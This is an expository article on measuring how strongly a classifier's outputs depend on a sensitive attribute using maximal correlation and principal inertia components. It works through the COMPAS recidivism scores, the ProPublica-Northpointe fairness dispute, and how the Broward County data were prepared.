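# Auditing black-box classifiers for dependence on sensitive attributes with maximal correlation and principal inertia components: the COMPAS case

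## The question the audit asks, and the dispute over COMPAS

An audit for dependence on a sensitive attribute measures how strongly a decision system's outputs for a set of people are statistically related to a trait such as race, sex or age. This trait is the sensitive attribute, written A. The dependence is zero if knowing a person's race does not help at all in guessing the system's output for that person, and complete if race determines the output. Most systems fall somewhere in between.

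The most familiar case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely people in the US criminal justice system are to reoffend. In 2016 a group of journalists and the company that makes the tool reached opposite conclusions about whether it was fair to Black defendants.

### Classifiers, thresholds and black boxes

A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a category, such as "likely to reoffend" or "unlikely to reoffend". Many classifiers first compute a numerical score and then compare it with a threshold, the cut-off at which a case counts as positive. The people who set the threshold need not be the people who built the score. COMPAS returns a decile score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10, which its maker sorts into low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica counts a score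 of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to score 5 or more. When ProPublica raised the threshold to 8, the ratio rose to about three, although the scores had not changed.

A black-box classifier is one whose workings the auditor cannot see, though the auditor can sometimes feed it cases and record its outputs. *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for models that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface. The method alters the data until the other columns no longer predict a given feature, such as race, then runs the same model on the altered data and treats the loss of accuracy as a measure of that feature's influence. It alters the other columns because of cases like redlining, where a lender leaves race out of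 the decision but uses the zip code, which in a segregated city stands in for race.

Other auditors, including those who audited COMPAS, have no model to query, only a file of its past outputs with one row per person. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, wrote auditing software for both situations but prefer to have the model, because a file of results is easy to fabricate. Fabrication is less of a concern here than usual, since ProPublica got the scores through a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and not from the vendor. The more lasting limitation is that the auditor cannot change a defendant's age or record and ask for a new score. The audit can establish how the outputs and the sensitive attribute are associated among the people actually scored, but not which inputs produced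 the association.

### What COMPAS is, and how it came into the courtroom

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, Inc., now called equivant, designed the tool for corrections departments, whose staff use it to place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Equivant's web page *Behind-the-Scenes* dates the original version to 1996, but the *Risk Assessment Tool Profile* from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance gives 2004. The profile also lists 137 items, a required interview and a completion time of one hour.

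Risk tools of this sort began in probation and parole offices and later spread to sentencing. The leading decision on the use of COMPAS in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that put him at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The trial judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation.

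Loomis appealed on due process grounds. Northpointe treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that a score built on group data denied him an individual sentence, and he objected to any use of gender. He contended that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, but the State answered that it only compared each offender with a reference group of the same sex.

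The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It reasoned that although he could not inspect the calculation, he could check the recorded answers about his criminal history and dispute the resulting scores. It also accepted the use of gender as a way to improve accuracy. But judges may not use the risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must warn in writing, among other things, that the weights are secret and that some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately place minority offenders in the higher-risk classes. The studies the court had in mind included ProPublica's, published seven weeks earlier. The court expressly declined to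 judge whether any of this research was right.

COMPAS is still in use. Northpointe and two other justice software firms joined under the equivant name in January 2017, according to equivant's *Continuing The Success*. CPOC's *equivant Supervision and Pretrial*, a profile on the website of California's chief probation officers, uses the business's current name and lists the Northpointe Suite as its main product. Wisconsin staff completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025), and the results guide supervision levels and program placement. The maker also offers a shorter revised version, COMPAS-R Core, which it advertises as more transparent about the weight of each item. The scores in ProPublica's file come from one Florida county in 2013 and 2014, so findings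 about them may not apply to the assessments Wisconsin uses today.

### The 2016 dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by ProPublica on May 23, reported that software used across the country to predict future criminals was biased against Black people. ProPublica matched the Broward County scores to public criminal records and counted as a recidivist anyone arrested for a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The tool's errors tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a score of 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

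Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison, because someone reading a score doesn't yet know whether the person will reoffend. It argued that the reader needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone who receives it, and showed that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups. A team of criminologists who re-examined the scores defended them for much the same reason.

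ProPublica's own figures support Northpointe's factual claim. Among defendants who scored 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' percentages can come from the same table of counts, but they disagree about which denominator to use. ProPublica groups people by whether they reoffended and looks at their scores, while Northpointe groups them by score and looks at whether they reoffended.

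ProPublica and Northpointe both measure reoffending by arrests and charges, which depend on policing as well as on conduct. ProPublica cites a 2013 study of another risk tool whose authors suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of true recidivism. If that is so in Broward County, it affects both ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's defense.

### Three fairness criteria in one example

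Imagine two groups, blue and green, of 100 people each. Fifty people in the blue group and 35 in the green group will reoffend, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 35%. Two classifiers, P and Q, flag some people as likely to reoffend. They differ only on the green group.

| | Blue, under P or Q | Green, under P | Green, under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffends, flagged | 40 | 28 | 20 |
| Reoffends, not flagged | 10 | 7 | 15 |
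| Does not reoffend, flagged | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Does not reoffend, not flagged | 40 | 52 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of all people whom the classifier labels correctly. It is 80% in every column, so it does not distinguish P from Q. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who do not reoffend. It is 20% (10 of 50) in the blue group, and in the green group it is 20% (13 of 65) under P and 8% (5 of 65) under Q. The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who do reoffend. It is 20% in the blue group, and in the green group it is 20% under P and 43% under Q. ProPublica wrote that COMPAS predicted recidivism correctly 61% of the time, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. That figure is the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, while accuracy, calculated from the same counts, is about 65%.

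Independence, also called demographic parity, requires the output to be unrelated to A, so that the same share of each group is flagged. Neither classifier meets it. Both flag 50% of the blue group, but P flags 41% of the green group and Q flags 25%. The criterion does not depend on what people go on to do. A classifier that predicted perfectly who would offend would fail it, because it would flag 50 blue people and 35 green people.

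Separation requires that the output be unrelated to A among people with the same actual outcome. For a yes/no classifier, this means equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, so separation is also called error-rate parity or equalized odds. P satisfies separation, but Q does not. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violates it.

Sufficiency instead requires that the actual outcome be unrelated to A among people with the same output. Q satisfies it, because in both groups 80% of flagged people reoffend (40 of 50 and 20 of 25), as do 20% of those not flagged. Under P, 80% of flagged blue people reoffend, compared with 68% of flagged green people, so P fails it. For a score with ten values, the requirement applies at each value and is very close to what statisticians call calibration by group. Northpointe's defense of COMPAS relied on this kind of criterion.

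Yuan and Wang ran all three kinds of test on the ProPublica data, comparing Black defendants with everyone else and allowing a gap of up to 0.2. The share of people flagged differed by 0.26 and the two error rates by 0.22 and 0.23, so COMPAS failed on independence and separation. The rate of reoffending among flagged people differed by only 0.06, so COMPAS passed the third test. These results depend heavily on the allowed gap, and COMPAS would have passed on separation if the limit had been 0.25. Yuan and Wang took 0.2 from a rule of thumb in US employment law, under which a minority group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. That rule concerns a ratio, but they apply it to differences.

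### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

P satisfies separation and Q satisfies sufficiency, and no adjustment would produce a classifier that does both. The reason lies in the odds, the number of people who reoffend for each one who does not. A flag multiplies a group's odds by the share of reoffenders who get flagged divided by the false positive rate. Separation makes this factor the same in both groups, and for P it is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The blue group starts at 50 to 50, so the odds among its flagged members are 4 to 1, and 80% of them reoffend. The green group starts at 35 to 65, so the odds among its flagged members are 140 to 65, and 68% of them reoffend. Because these rates differ, sufficiency fails. Both conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. With no false positives, everyone flagged reoffends in both groups, and the same argument applied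 to people without a flag then requires that there be no false negatives either. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved results of this kind in 2016. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan worked with scores instead of flags. They showed that, with the same two exceptions, scores calibrated within each group cannot have equal averages across groups both among reoffenders and among everyone else.

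In ProPublica's counts, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, or starting odds of 1.06 and 0.65. ProPublica also reports the multiplying factor, technically called the positive likelihood ratio, as 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. Multiplying the starting odds by these factors gives odds of about 1.71 and 1.45, equivalent to the 63% and 59% on which Northpointe could rely. A score of 5 or more was weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one, but the higher base rate for Black defendants offset this. If the factor had been 1.94 for both groups, as it was for the whole sample, the two percentages would have been about 67% and 56%.

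The same relation, rearranged, shows how much of the gap in false positives the base rates could account for. Write p for the base rate and v for the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate).

Suppose a tool had v = 61% and a false negative rate of 37% in both groups, roughly the values for the whole Broward sample. Its false positive rates would still have to be about 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 17 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica found. A large gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't prove that the designers did anything specific to race. The arithmetic doesn't excuse the gap either, because just as many people are wrongly flagged whatever the cause, and the base rates depend on arrest records. The base rates also come from a file in which *ProPublica's COMPAS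 Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error.

### What the auditor wants to know

The theorem shows that a tool like COMPAS must fail at least one of the two tests. It does not establish which test to prefer, which depends on what the score is for and who is harmed by each kind of mistake. An auditor can do useful work before anyone makes that choice, because all three criteria have the same form. Each requires zero dependence between two variables. For independence, these are the output and the attribute; for separation, the output and the attribute among people with the same outcome; and for sufficiency, the outcome and the attribute among people with the same score. An auditor who can measure dependence can therefore report how far a system is from meeting any of the criteria, whereas a test with a tolerance gives only a pass or a fail.

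Differences between percentages are an awkward measure for this purpose. Each compares two groups at one threshold, whereas COMPAS's ten scores and the six racial categories in the Broward records make sixty combinations. Averages can miss a relation between score and group entirely. If a tool gave half of one group a 5 and the other half a 6, and gave half of a second group a 1 and the other half a 10, both groups would average 5.5, but anyone who saw a person's score could always identify their group.

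The auditor asks how strongly the output depends on the attribute, what pattern the dependence follows across groups and scores, and whether it is stronger or weaker than another model's would be on the same people.

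## Maximal correlation and principal inertia components defined

An audit of COMPAS has to relate ten scores to six racial categories. Ordinary correlation requires numbers for both, but the categories have no numerical order. Maximal correlation, written ρ, is the largest correlation that any assignment of numbers to the categories and scores can produce. The principal inertia components split the same dependence into separate patterns and give the strength of each.

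### From ordinary correlation to maximal correlation

The ordinary, or Pearson, correlation of two numerical variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the data follow a straight line. Suppose a tool gives low, medium or high scores to two groups of equal size, in these proportions:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
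| Group 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If an auditor codes the scores as 1, 2 and 3, both groups average 2, so the Pearson correlation between group and score is 0. But the score is still quite informative about the group, because group 1 makes up 80% of the people who score low or high, and group 2 makes up 80% of those who score medium.

The coding causes the problem. The auditor could instead code low and high as +1 and medium as −1, with group 1 as +1 and group 2 as −1. Each variable is then +1 for half of all people and −1 for the other half, so both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is the average product of the two numbers. The two numbers are equal for 80% of people and opposite for 20%, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

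No other coding does better, so ρ = 0.6. In symbols, with A for the attribute and S for the score,

ρ(A; S) = sup E[f(A) g(S)],

where E is the average over all people, and f and g range over all functions with E[f(A)] = E[g(S)] = 0 and E[f(A)²] = E[g(S)²] = 1. Without those conditions, one could make the average product as large as one liked by multiplying a coding by a big number. "Sup" stands for supremum, the smallest number that no pair of functions exceeds. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) has an example, built from counts with no upper limit, in which pairs of functions come as close to a correlation of 1 as one likes but no pair reaches it. In a table with finitely many rows and columns a best pair always exists, and the supremum is an ordinary maximum.

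Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013), in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*, recount a shortcut that shows why 0.6 is the limit. For any fixed coding f of the attribute, the best coding of the score gives each score the average of f among the people who received it, rescaled to variance 1. The search therefore runs over f alone:

ρ² = max E[ E[f(A) | S]² ].

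With two groups, only one f has mean 0 and variance 1, apart from a change of sign, so there is no need to search over f. In the example, the average of f is 0.6 among people who score low or high and −0.6 among those who score medium. The square of this average is 0.36 at every score, so the maximal correlation is √0.36 = 0.6.

By the same formula, ρ² is the largest share of variance that the score can account for in any coding of the attribute. In *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017) express the same result as an estimation error, with 1 − ρ² the smallest mean squared error possible when estimating a standardised function of one variable from the other.

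ρ also limits guessing. *Bounds on inference* (2013) contains a proof that, with m groups of equal size, someone who sees only the score can beat the chance rate of 1/m by at most ρ(1 − 1/m). In the example the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80% correct. The obvious rule, "group 2 if medium, otherwise group 1", reaches it.

An audit at a single threshold would find much weaker dependence. If only a high score counts as a flag, the tool flags 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. The correlation between flag and group, called the phi coefficient (φ) when both variables are binary, is about 0.35. If a medium score also counts, the tool flags 60% of group 1 and 90% of group 2. The magnitude of φ is still about 0.35, but group 2 now has the higher rate.

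### Computing the measures from a table

Nobody has to search through functions by hand. Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon (2019), in *Correspondence Analysis Using Neural Networks*, set out the standard calculation, which starts from a contingency table, a table of counts for each combination of group and score:

1. Divide every count by the total number of people, which gives proportions p(a, s). The row sums p(a) and column sums p(s) are the margins.
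2. Subtract p(a) p(s) from each cell. This is the proportion to expect there if group and score were independent.
3. Divide each result by the square root of p(a) p(s).
4. Take the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix.

A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of layers. Each layer is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, scaled by a number called the singular value. The columns of different layers are at right angles, and so are the rows.

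Here the singular values are correlations, and the largest is ρ. Their squares, in descending order, are the principal inertia components λ1, λ2 and so on, so λ1 = ρ². Dividing the entries of each column by the square root of p(a), and those of each row by the square root of p(s), gives pairs of codings called the principal functions, fi and gi. The first pair, f1 and g1, attains the correlation ρ. Each later pair attains the largest correlation possible for functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

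In the two-group example, 0.2 of all people are in group 1 and score low, against an expected 0.125. Dividing the difference, 0.075, by the square root of 0.125 gives 0.21. The first row of the matrix is 0.21, −0.30, 0.21, and the second row is the same with the signs reversed. One layer reproduces this matrix exactly, with singular value 0.6 and row vector 0.5, −0.71, 0.5. The square roots of the score margins are 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, and dividing the row vector by them entry by entry gives 1, −1, 1, the coding that produced 0.6 above.

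Some authors leave out the subtraction. The matrix then has an extra singular value that always equals 1, which corresponds to the constant functions and gives no information about dependence. This is why Anantharam and colleagues describe ρ as the second largest singular value.

A table with three groups can hold more than one pattern. Take 90 people:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
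| Group 1 | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| Group 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 8 | 17 |

If group and score were independent, every cell would contain 10 people. The singular values are 0.4 and 0.2, so ρ = 0.4, λ1 = 0.16 and λ2 = 0.04. The function f1 gives the three groups the values 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and g1 gives low, medium and high scores the same three values, so group 1 is associated with low scores and group 3 with high scores. The functions f2 and g2 both take the values 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71, which pair group 2 with the medium score. Reversing the signs of both functions in a pair changes nothing, so the signs matter only for showing which groups and scores go together.

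The number of components is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. A table of six racial categories by ten scores has five components.

Together with the margins, the components and principal functions contain everything in the table. The joint distribution follows from them by what correspondence analysts call the reconstitution formula:

p(a, s) = p(a) p(s) [1 + √λ1 f1(a) g1(s) + √λ2 f2(a) g2(s) + ...].

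For group 1 and a low score, this gives 10 × (1 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 17 people, as in the table. The first pattern alone gives 16. An auditor can use the same comparison to check how much of a large table one or two patterns explain.

The components add up to Pearson's chi-squared divided by the number of people, n. Chi-squared is calculated by taking the squared difference between the observed and expected count in each cell, dividing it by the expected count, and adding up the results. In the three-group table, chi-squared is 18 and n is 90, so 18/90 = 0.20 = 0.16 + 0.04. Cramér's V, a common summary of such tables, is the square root of the average component, here 0.32. It is lower than ρ because ρ is the square root of the larger component alone.

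The word "inertia" comes from mechanics by way of correspondence analysis, a method for drawing contingency tables as maps. In Calmon and colleagues' geometric explanation, each score is a point whose position represents the group composition of the people who received it, and whose mass is the share of people with that score. The points coincide if every score has the same composition, and lie further from their centre of mass the more the compositions differ. With distances scaled by the size of each group, the total spread is chi-squared/n, and the λi are the amounts of spread along successive perpendicular axes. Hsu and colleagues prove that the axes of correspondence analysis are the principal functions, so any statistics package that performs correspondence analysis can do the whole calculation.

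### Yes/no variables

When the attribute has two values, the table has two rows and only one component is left. Then ρ is the square root of chi-squared/n, and an auditor can skip the singular value decomposition. Anantharam and colleagues give the equivalent formula

ρ² = Σ p(a, s)² / (p(a) p(s)) − 1,

where the sum runs over all cells. In the two-group example the sum is 1.36, which gives 0.36 again.

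For a comparison of two groups, ρ adds no information to chi-squared and n. The method does add the principal function g1, which shows where on the score scale the dependence occurs. This function is positive at scores where one group makes up more than its overall share of people and negative where that group makes up less.

If the output is also yes/no, ρ is the absolute value of φ. Marchis, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Node-private community estimation in stochastic block models*, give the reason: every function of a two-valued variable is a straight-line function of it. Recoding along a straight line can change the sign of a correlation but not its size, so there is nothing to gain from the search. For a table with counts a and b in the first row and c and d in the second,

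φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

For the blue and green groups, classifier P has φ = 0.09 and classifier Q has φ = 0.26. Q is further from independence, although only Q satisfies sufficiency.

Both φ and ρ depend on the relative sizes of the groups as well as their flagging rates. Rates of 40% and 10% gave a φ of 0.35 when the groups were equal in size. If the group with the 40% rate makes up a tenth of the population, the same rates give 0.27. Two counties could use the same tool with the same rates for each race and get different values of ρ, so an auditor who compares populations should report the rates as well.

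### Properties an auditor relies on

*On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* lists the basic properties. The most important is that ρ is 0 only if the two variables are independent. A ρ of 0 therefore rules out every relation between them, whereas a Pearson correlation of 0 rules out only a linear one, and equal flagging rates rule out only a difference at one threshold. The independence criterion holds exactly when ρ is 0, and an auditor can test separation by computing ρ within each outcome and sufficiency by computing it within each score.

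According to *Monotone Measures for Non-Local Correlations* (2014), ρ is 1 exactly when the two variables have some data in common, that is, when a non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other. This can happen even when the score reveals almost nobody's group. Suppose one racial category has a single member, and that person is the only one with a score of 10. Then "belongs to this category" and "scored 10" are both true only of that person, so ρ = 1 even if race and score are unrelated among everyone else. A high ρ in a table with very small categories may therefore come from a handful of people.

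Relabelling a variable's values doesn't change ρ, because the definition already maximizes over every coding. For example, an auditor can number the scores from 1 to 10 or from 10 to 1, or replace them with letters. Swapping the two variables doesn't change ρ either.

However, ρ ignores the order of the scores. If group 1 instead receives low, medium and high scores in proportions 0.2/0.4/0.4 and group 2 in proportions 0.8/0.1/0.1, the columns of the original table are only reordered, so ρ is still 0.6. But group 1 now scores higher on average, whereas the groups had equal averages in the original table. An auditor can distinguish these cases only by looking at the principal functions or the table itself.

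The property with the most practical use is the data-processing inequality. Suppose someone turns the score S into a new output T using S alone, with or without an element of chance. Then

ρ(A; T) ≤ ρ(A; S).

*Estimating large causal polytrees from small samples* (2022) contains a short proof that S can reach any correlation with the attribute A that T can. The proof starts with any coding of T that has mean 0 and variance 1, and averages it among people with the same value of S, which gives a function of S. Because T depends on A only through S, this function has the same average product with any coding of A as the original coding of T. Its variance is at most 1, because averaging never increases variance, so its correlation with A is at least as strong.

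The inequality covers thresholds, rounding, random noise and the merging of deciles into low, medium and high. It also applies to processing of the sensitive attribute, such as merging groups. In the three-group example, merging groups 2 and 3 lowers ρ from 0.40 to 0.36, and merging groups 1 and 3 lowers it to 0.20. Yuan and Wang merged groups in this way when they compared Black defendants with everyone else, which may have hidden differences among the other categories.

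Calmon and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which every component shrinks:

λk(A; T) ≤ λ1(S; T) × λk(A; S).

The inequality is reversed in an earlier sentence of their paper but correct in the theorem. Suppose a yes/no output flags half of all people and has a ρ of 0.6 with the attribute. If a clerk reverses one flag in ten at random, the correlation between old and new flags is 0.8, and ρ with the attribute falls to at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

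This bound is guaranteed only if T uses S alone. A threshold that differs by race also uses A, and so, in effect, does a judge who reads the score with the rest of the file and sees the defendant in court. In both cases, the final decision can depend on race more strongly than the score does. An audit of COMPAS scores therefore limits how strongly decisions can depend on race when one threshold is applied to everyone, but it sets no such limit for sentences in cases like that of Eric Loomis.

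The shrinking factor also does not carry over to every other measure of dependence. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. The information theorists Elza Erkip and Thomas Cover published a version of the inequality in which at most a fraction ρ² of the mutual information remains after processing, and later papers relied on it. Anantharam and colleagues found a counterexample in which ρ² is 0.6 but 61.1% of the information remains. The correct limit in that case is 63.2%. Mutual information still obeys its own data-processing inequality, so only the size of the factor was wrong.

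### What a threshold can lose

The data-processing inequality guarantees that a threshold cannot raise ρ but leaves open how far ρ falls. For a yes/no attribute there is an exact answer. The average of f1 among people with score s is ρ g1(s), so the correlation of any flag with the attribute is

|φ| = ρ × |correlation between g1(S) and the flag|.

In the first example, g1 is 1, −1, 1. A flag for high scores has a correlation of 0.58 with g1, and 0.6 × 0.58 gives the 0.35 found earlier. In the reordered example, g1 is −1, 1, 1. A cut between low and medium matches g1 exactly, so φ is the full 0.6. A threshold captures the dependence well when the group's share of people rises or falls in one step along the scale, and poorly when the share rises and then falls.

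Thresholding a score can remove all of its dependence on group. The tool that scores everyone in one group 5 or 6 and everyone in the other 1 or 10 has ρ = 1. A threshold at 5 gives a φ of 0.58. A threshold at 6 flags half of each group, so φ is 0 and the tool satisfies demographic parity exactly.

Drach, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints*, study the loss in general. They define a restricted maximal correlation in which f may take at most M different values and g at most N. A yes/no flag corresponds to N = 2. Their bounds depend on D, the smallest mean squared error with which a function of only N values can approximate the best coding g1. If the restriction applies to the score alone, the squared correlation that survives is at most

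λ1 − (λ1 − λ2) D.

If a few values approximate g1 well, D is near 0 and the bound permits a grouping that loses almost nothing. If g1 takes many widely spread values and the first pattern is much stronger than the second, every grouping of the scores loses a lot. With a yes/no attribute, λ2 is 0 and the best grouping attains the bound λ1(1 − D) exactly. That grouping need not be a threshold on the score. In the first example, it puts low and high together, which no threshold can do.

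Drach and colleagues work through the case of two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. Here the best codings are the variables themselves, so maximal and ordinary correlation coincide. If both variables are reduced to yes/no, the largest possible correlation is (2/π) arcsin ρ, which is reached by splitting each at its mean. Even with this split, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33, and when the dependence is weak, about 64% of the correlation remains. Their general bound allows up to 0.41 when ρ = 0.5, so it can be somewhat loose.

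An auditor of COMPAS usually faces a milder version of this problem, because race is already a category and the auditor cuts only the score. If g1(S) is roughly bell-shaped, the formula for |φ| implies that a cut in the middle keeps about 80% of ρ. A cut in the tail, such as one that flags only the top decile, would keep less.

### History and a warning about names

Statisticians have discovered these measures several times. Makur, Wornell and Zheng (2020), in *On Estimation of Modal Decompositions*, trace the decomposition to H. O. Hirschfeld, who in 1935 asked how correlation applies to contingency tables. Hans Gebelein followed in 1941, and *On Bivariate Stochastic Connection* (1960) credits him with the first definition of maximal correlation. Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, proposed seven postulates for a good measure of dependence and showed that maximal correlation satisfies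 all of them. Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, notes that no other measure Rényi considered did. Maximal correlation is also called the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) coefficient.

In 1975 Hans Witsenhausen used ρ to solve a problem about agreement. Two people each see one side of a long series of independent paired observations, and each must make a yes/no decision whose outcome isn't nearly certain in advance. However long the series is, they can make their decisions agree almost always only if ρ = 1, because pooling independent pairs never raises ρ above the largest value for a single pair.

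Jean-Paul Benzécri and others in France developed the decomposition into correspondence analysis, mainly to plot data. Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman arrived at it again in 1985 through an algorithm that finds the most correlated pair of functions by averaging back and forth between the two variables. Andreas Buja connected that algorithm with correspondence analysis in 1990. In 2017, Calmon and colleagues borrowed the name "principal inertia components" from correspondence analysis and used the components to study how well someone who sees released data can infer a private trait. This is very close to an auditor's question of how well race can be inferred from a score.

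The terminology varies because the ideas have been rediscovered so many times, and the most confusing difference is whether a "component" is a correlation or its square. In correspondence analysis it is the square. *Correlated Embeddings of Pairs of Dependent Random Variables* (Hsu, Salamatian and Calmon, 2018) uses both meanings. Its introduction defines λi as the correlation and equates λ1 with maximal correlation, but its later formal definition makes λi the squared correlation. *Bounds on inference* has the same inconsistency. Makur and colleagues use unsquared singular values and number them from 0, so ρ is σ1, while Drach and colleagues number them from 1, so ρ is σ2.

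The difference between ρ and its square, λ1, is large at the values that audits tend to produce. A ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a λ1 of 0.09, so a reader who confuses the two will greatly overestimate or underestimate a model's dependence on race. If a paper also reports the counts for a yes/no attribute, the reader can check which one it published by computing chi-squared/n, which equals λ1, and its square root, which equals ρ.

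## Preparing the COMPAS data

Maximal correlation depends only on the counts in a contingency table, so an auditor's choices in building the table affect the result. For COMPAS, the auditor must decide whom to include, how finely to divide the scores and racial categories, and what to accept as evidence of reoffending. ProPublica made most of these choices in 2016, and later researchers usually adopted them along with the data.

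### How ProPublica built the file

The Broward County Sheriff's Office gave ProPublica the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, so ProPublica dropped assessments from parole, probation and other stages. That left 11,757 people, each with scores for general recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court.

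To find out whether the people scored had reoffended, ProPublica downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period through April 1, 2016. It matched the records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica used jail and prison records to determine how long each person spent in custody.

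ProPublica also had to work out which offense had led to each assessment, because only later offenses count as reoffending. It looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the screening. Barenstein counted 688 people with more than one screening date among the 11,757, and ProPublica kept one date for each.

| Stage | People left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| All people scored | 18,610 | |
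| Scored before trial | 11,757 | People assessed at other stages |
| First trimming | 10,331 | People with no matching case, and the last 756 ID numbers |
| Two-year file | 7,214 | People with no new arrest and less than two years at liberty |
| Filtered two-year file | 6,172 | Mainly people whose arrest and screening were more than 30 days apart |

Barenstein could find no reason for dropping the last 756 ID numbers. The argument for the final filter is clearer. If the dates are too far apart, ProPublica probably has the wrong offense. Responsibly's *Demo*, a documentation page for a fairness-auditing toolkit, repeats this argument. The same step also removes the two ordinary traffic offenses. In all, it removes 1,042 people but changes the makeup of the file very little. About 14% of both Black and white defendants drop out, and the share of people who reoffended rises from 45.1% to 45.5%.

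The 7,214-person file has 53 columns, according to *Predicting Crime*, a case study that repeats ProPublica's analysis. The columns include each person's name, date of birth, sex, race, juvenile and adult record, current charge, jail dates, scores and any new arrest. ProPublica has not updated the data since 2017, and nobody asked the people named in it for consent, as the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* points out.

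The COMPAS data lack most of the questionnaire answers used to compute the scores. According to the maker's documentation, the general recidivism score combines two age variables with subscales for criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to rebuild these subscales after adding the county's probation records. They could compute only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violence score. They had none of the items on work, education or drug use. An auditor can still measure how strongly the recorded score depends on race, but has only some of the inputs needed to explain that dependence.

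Some scores may also be wrong. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and very low violence scores, including one with 40 prior charges and a score of 1. According to the documentation, only the age variables can lower a score, so they suspect data entry errors, but they cannot confirm this without the formula. A mistaken score still belongs in the table for an audit of outputs, because it is the score officials had.

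### Which file and which output

An auditor can measure the relation between score and race on the 11,757 people scored before trial, because it involves no outcomes. The two-year files are less suitable because who is included depends partly on what happened after the screening. They omit people who spent most of the period in custody and had no new arrest. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It’s COMPASlicated*, warn that such people may have had higher scores than average, in which case omitting them narrows the range of scores. Measuring separation and sufficiency requires outcomes, and therefore a two-year file. To compare results with published ones, an auditor will also need the sample of 7,214 or 6,172 people that most other researchers used.

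The output can be the decile score, the three levels (low, medium and high) or a yes/no flag. By the data-processing inequality, moving from each to the next can only lower ρ or leave it unchanged. ProPublica combined medium and high because the maker's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. Quan, Booth and Wells (2018), in *Rank-based approach for estimating correlations in mixed ordinal data*, kept the three levels separate in their analysis of COMPAS. In their simulations, merging the top levels of a variable increased the error in the estimated correlation. Unlike maximal correlation, their method assumes that the levels are ranges of a hidden continuous variable, but merging levels loses the same kind of information in both cases.

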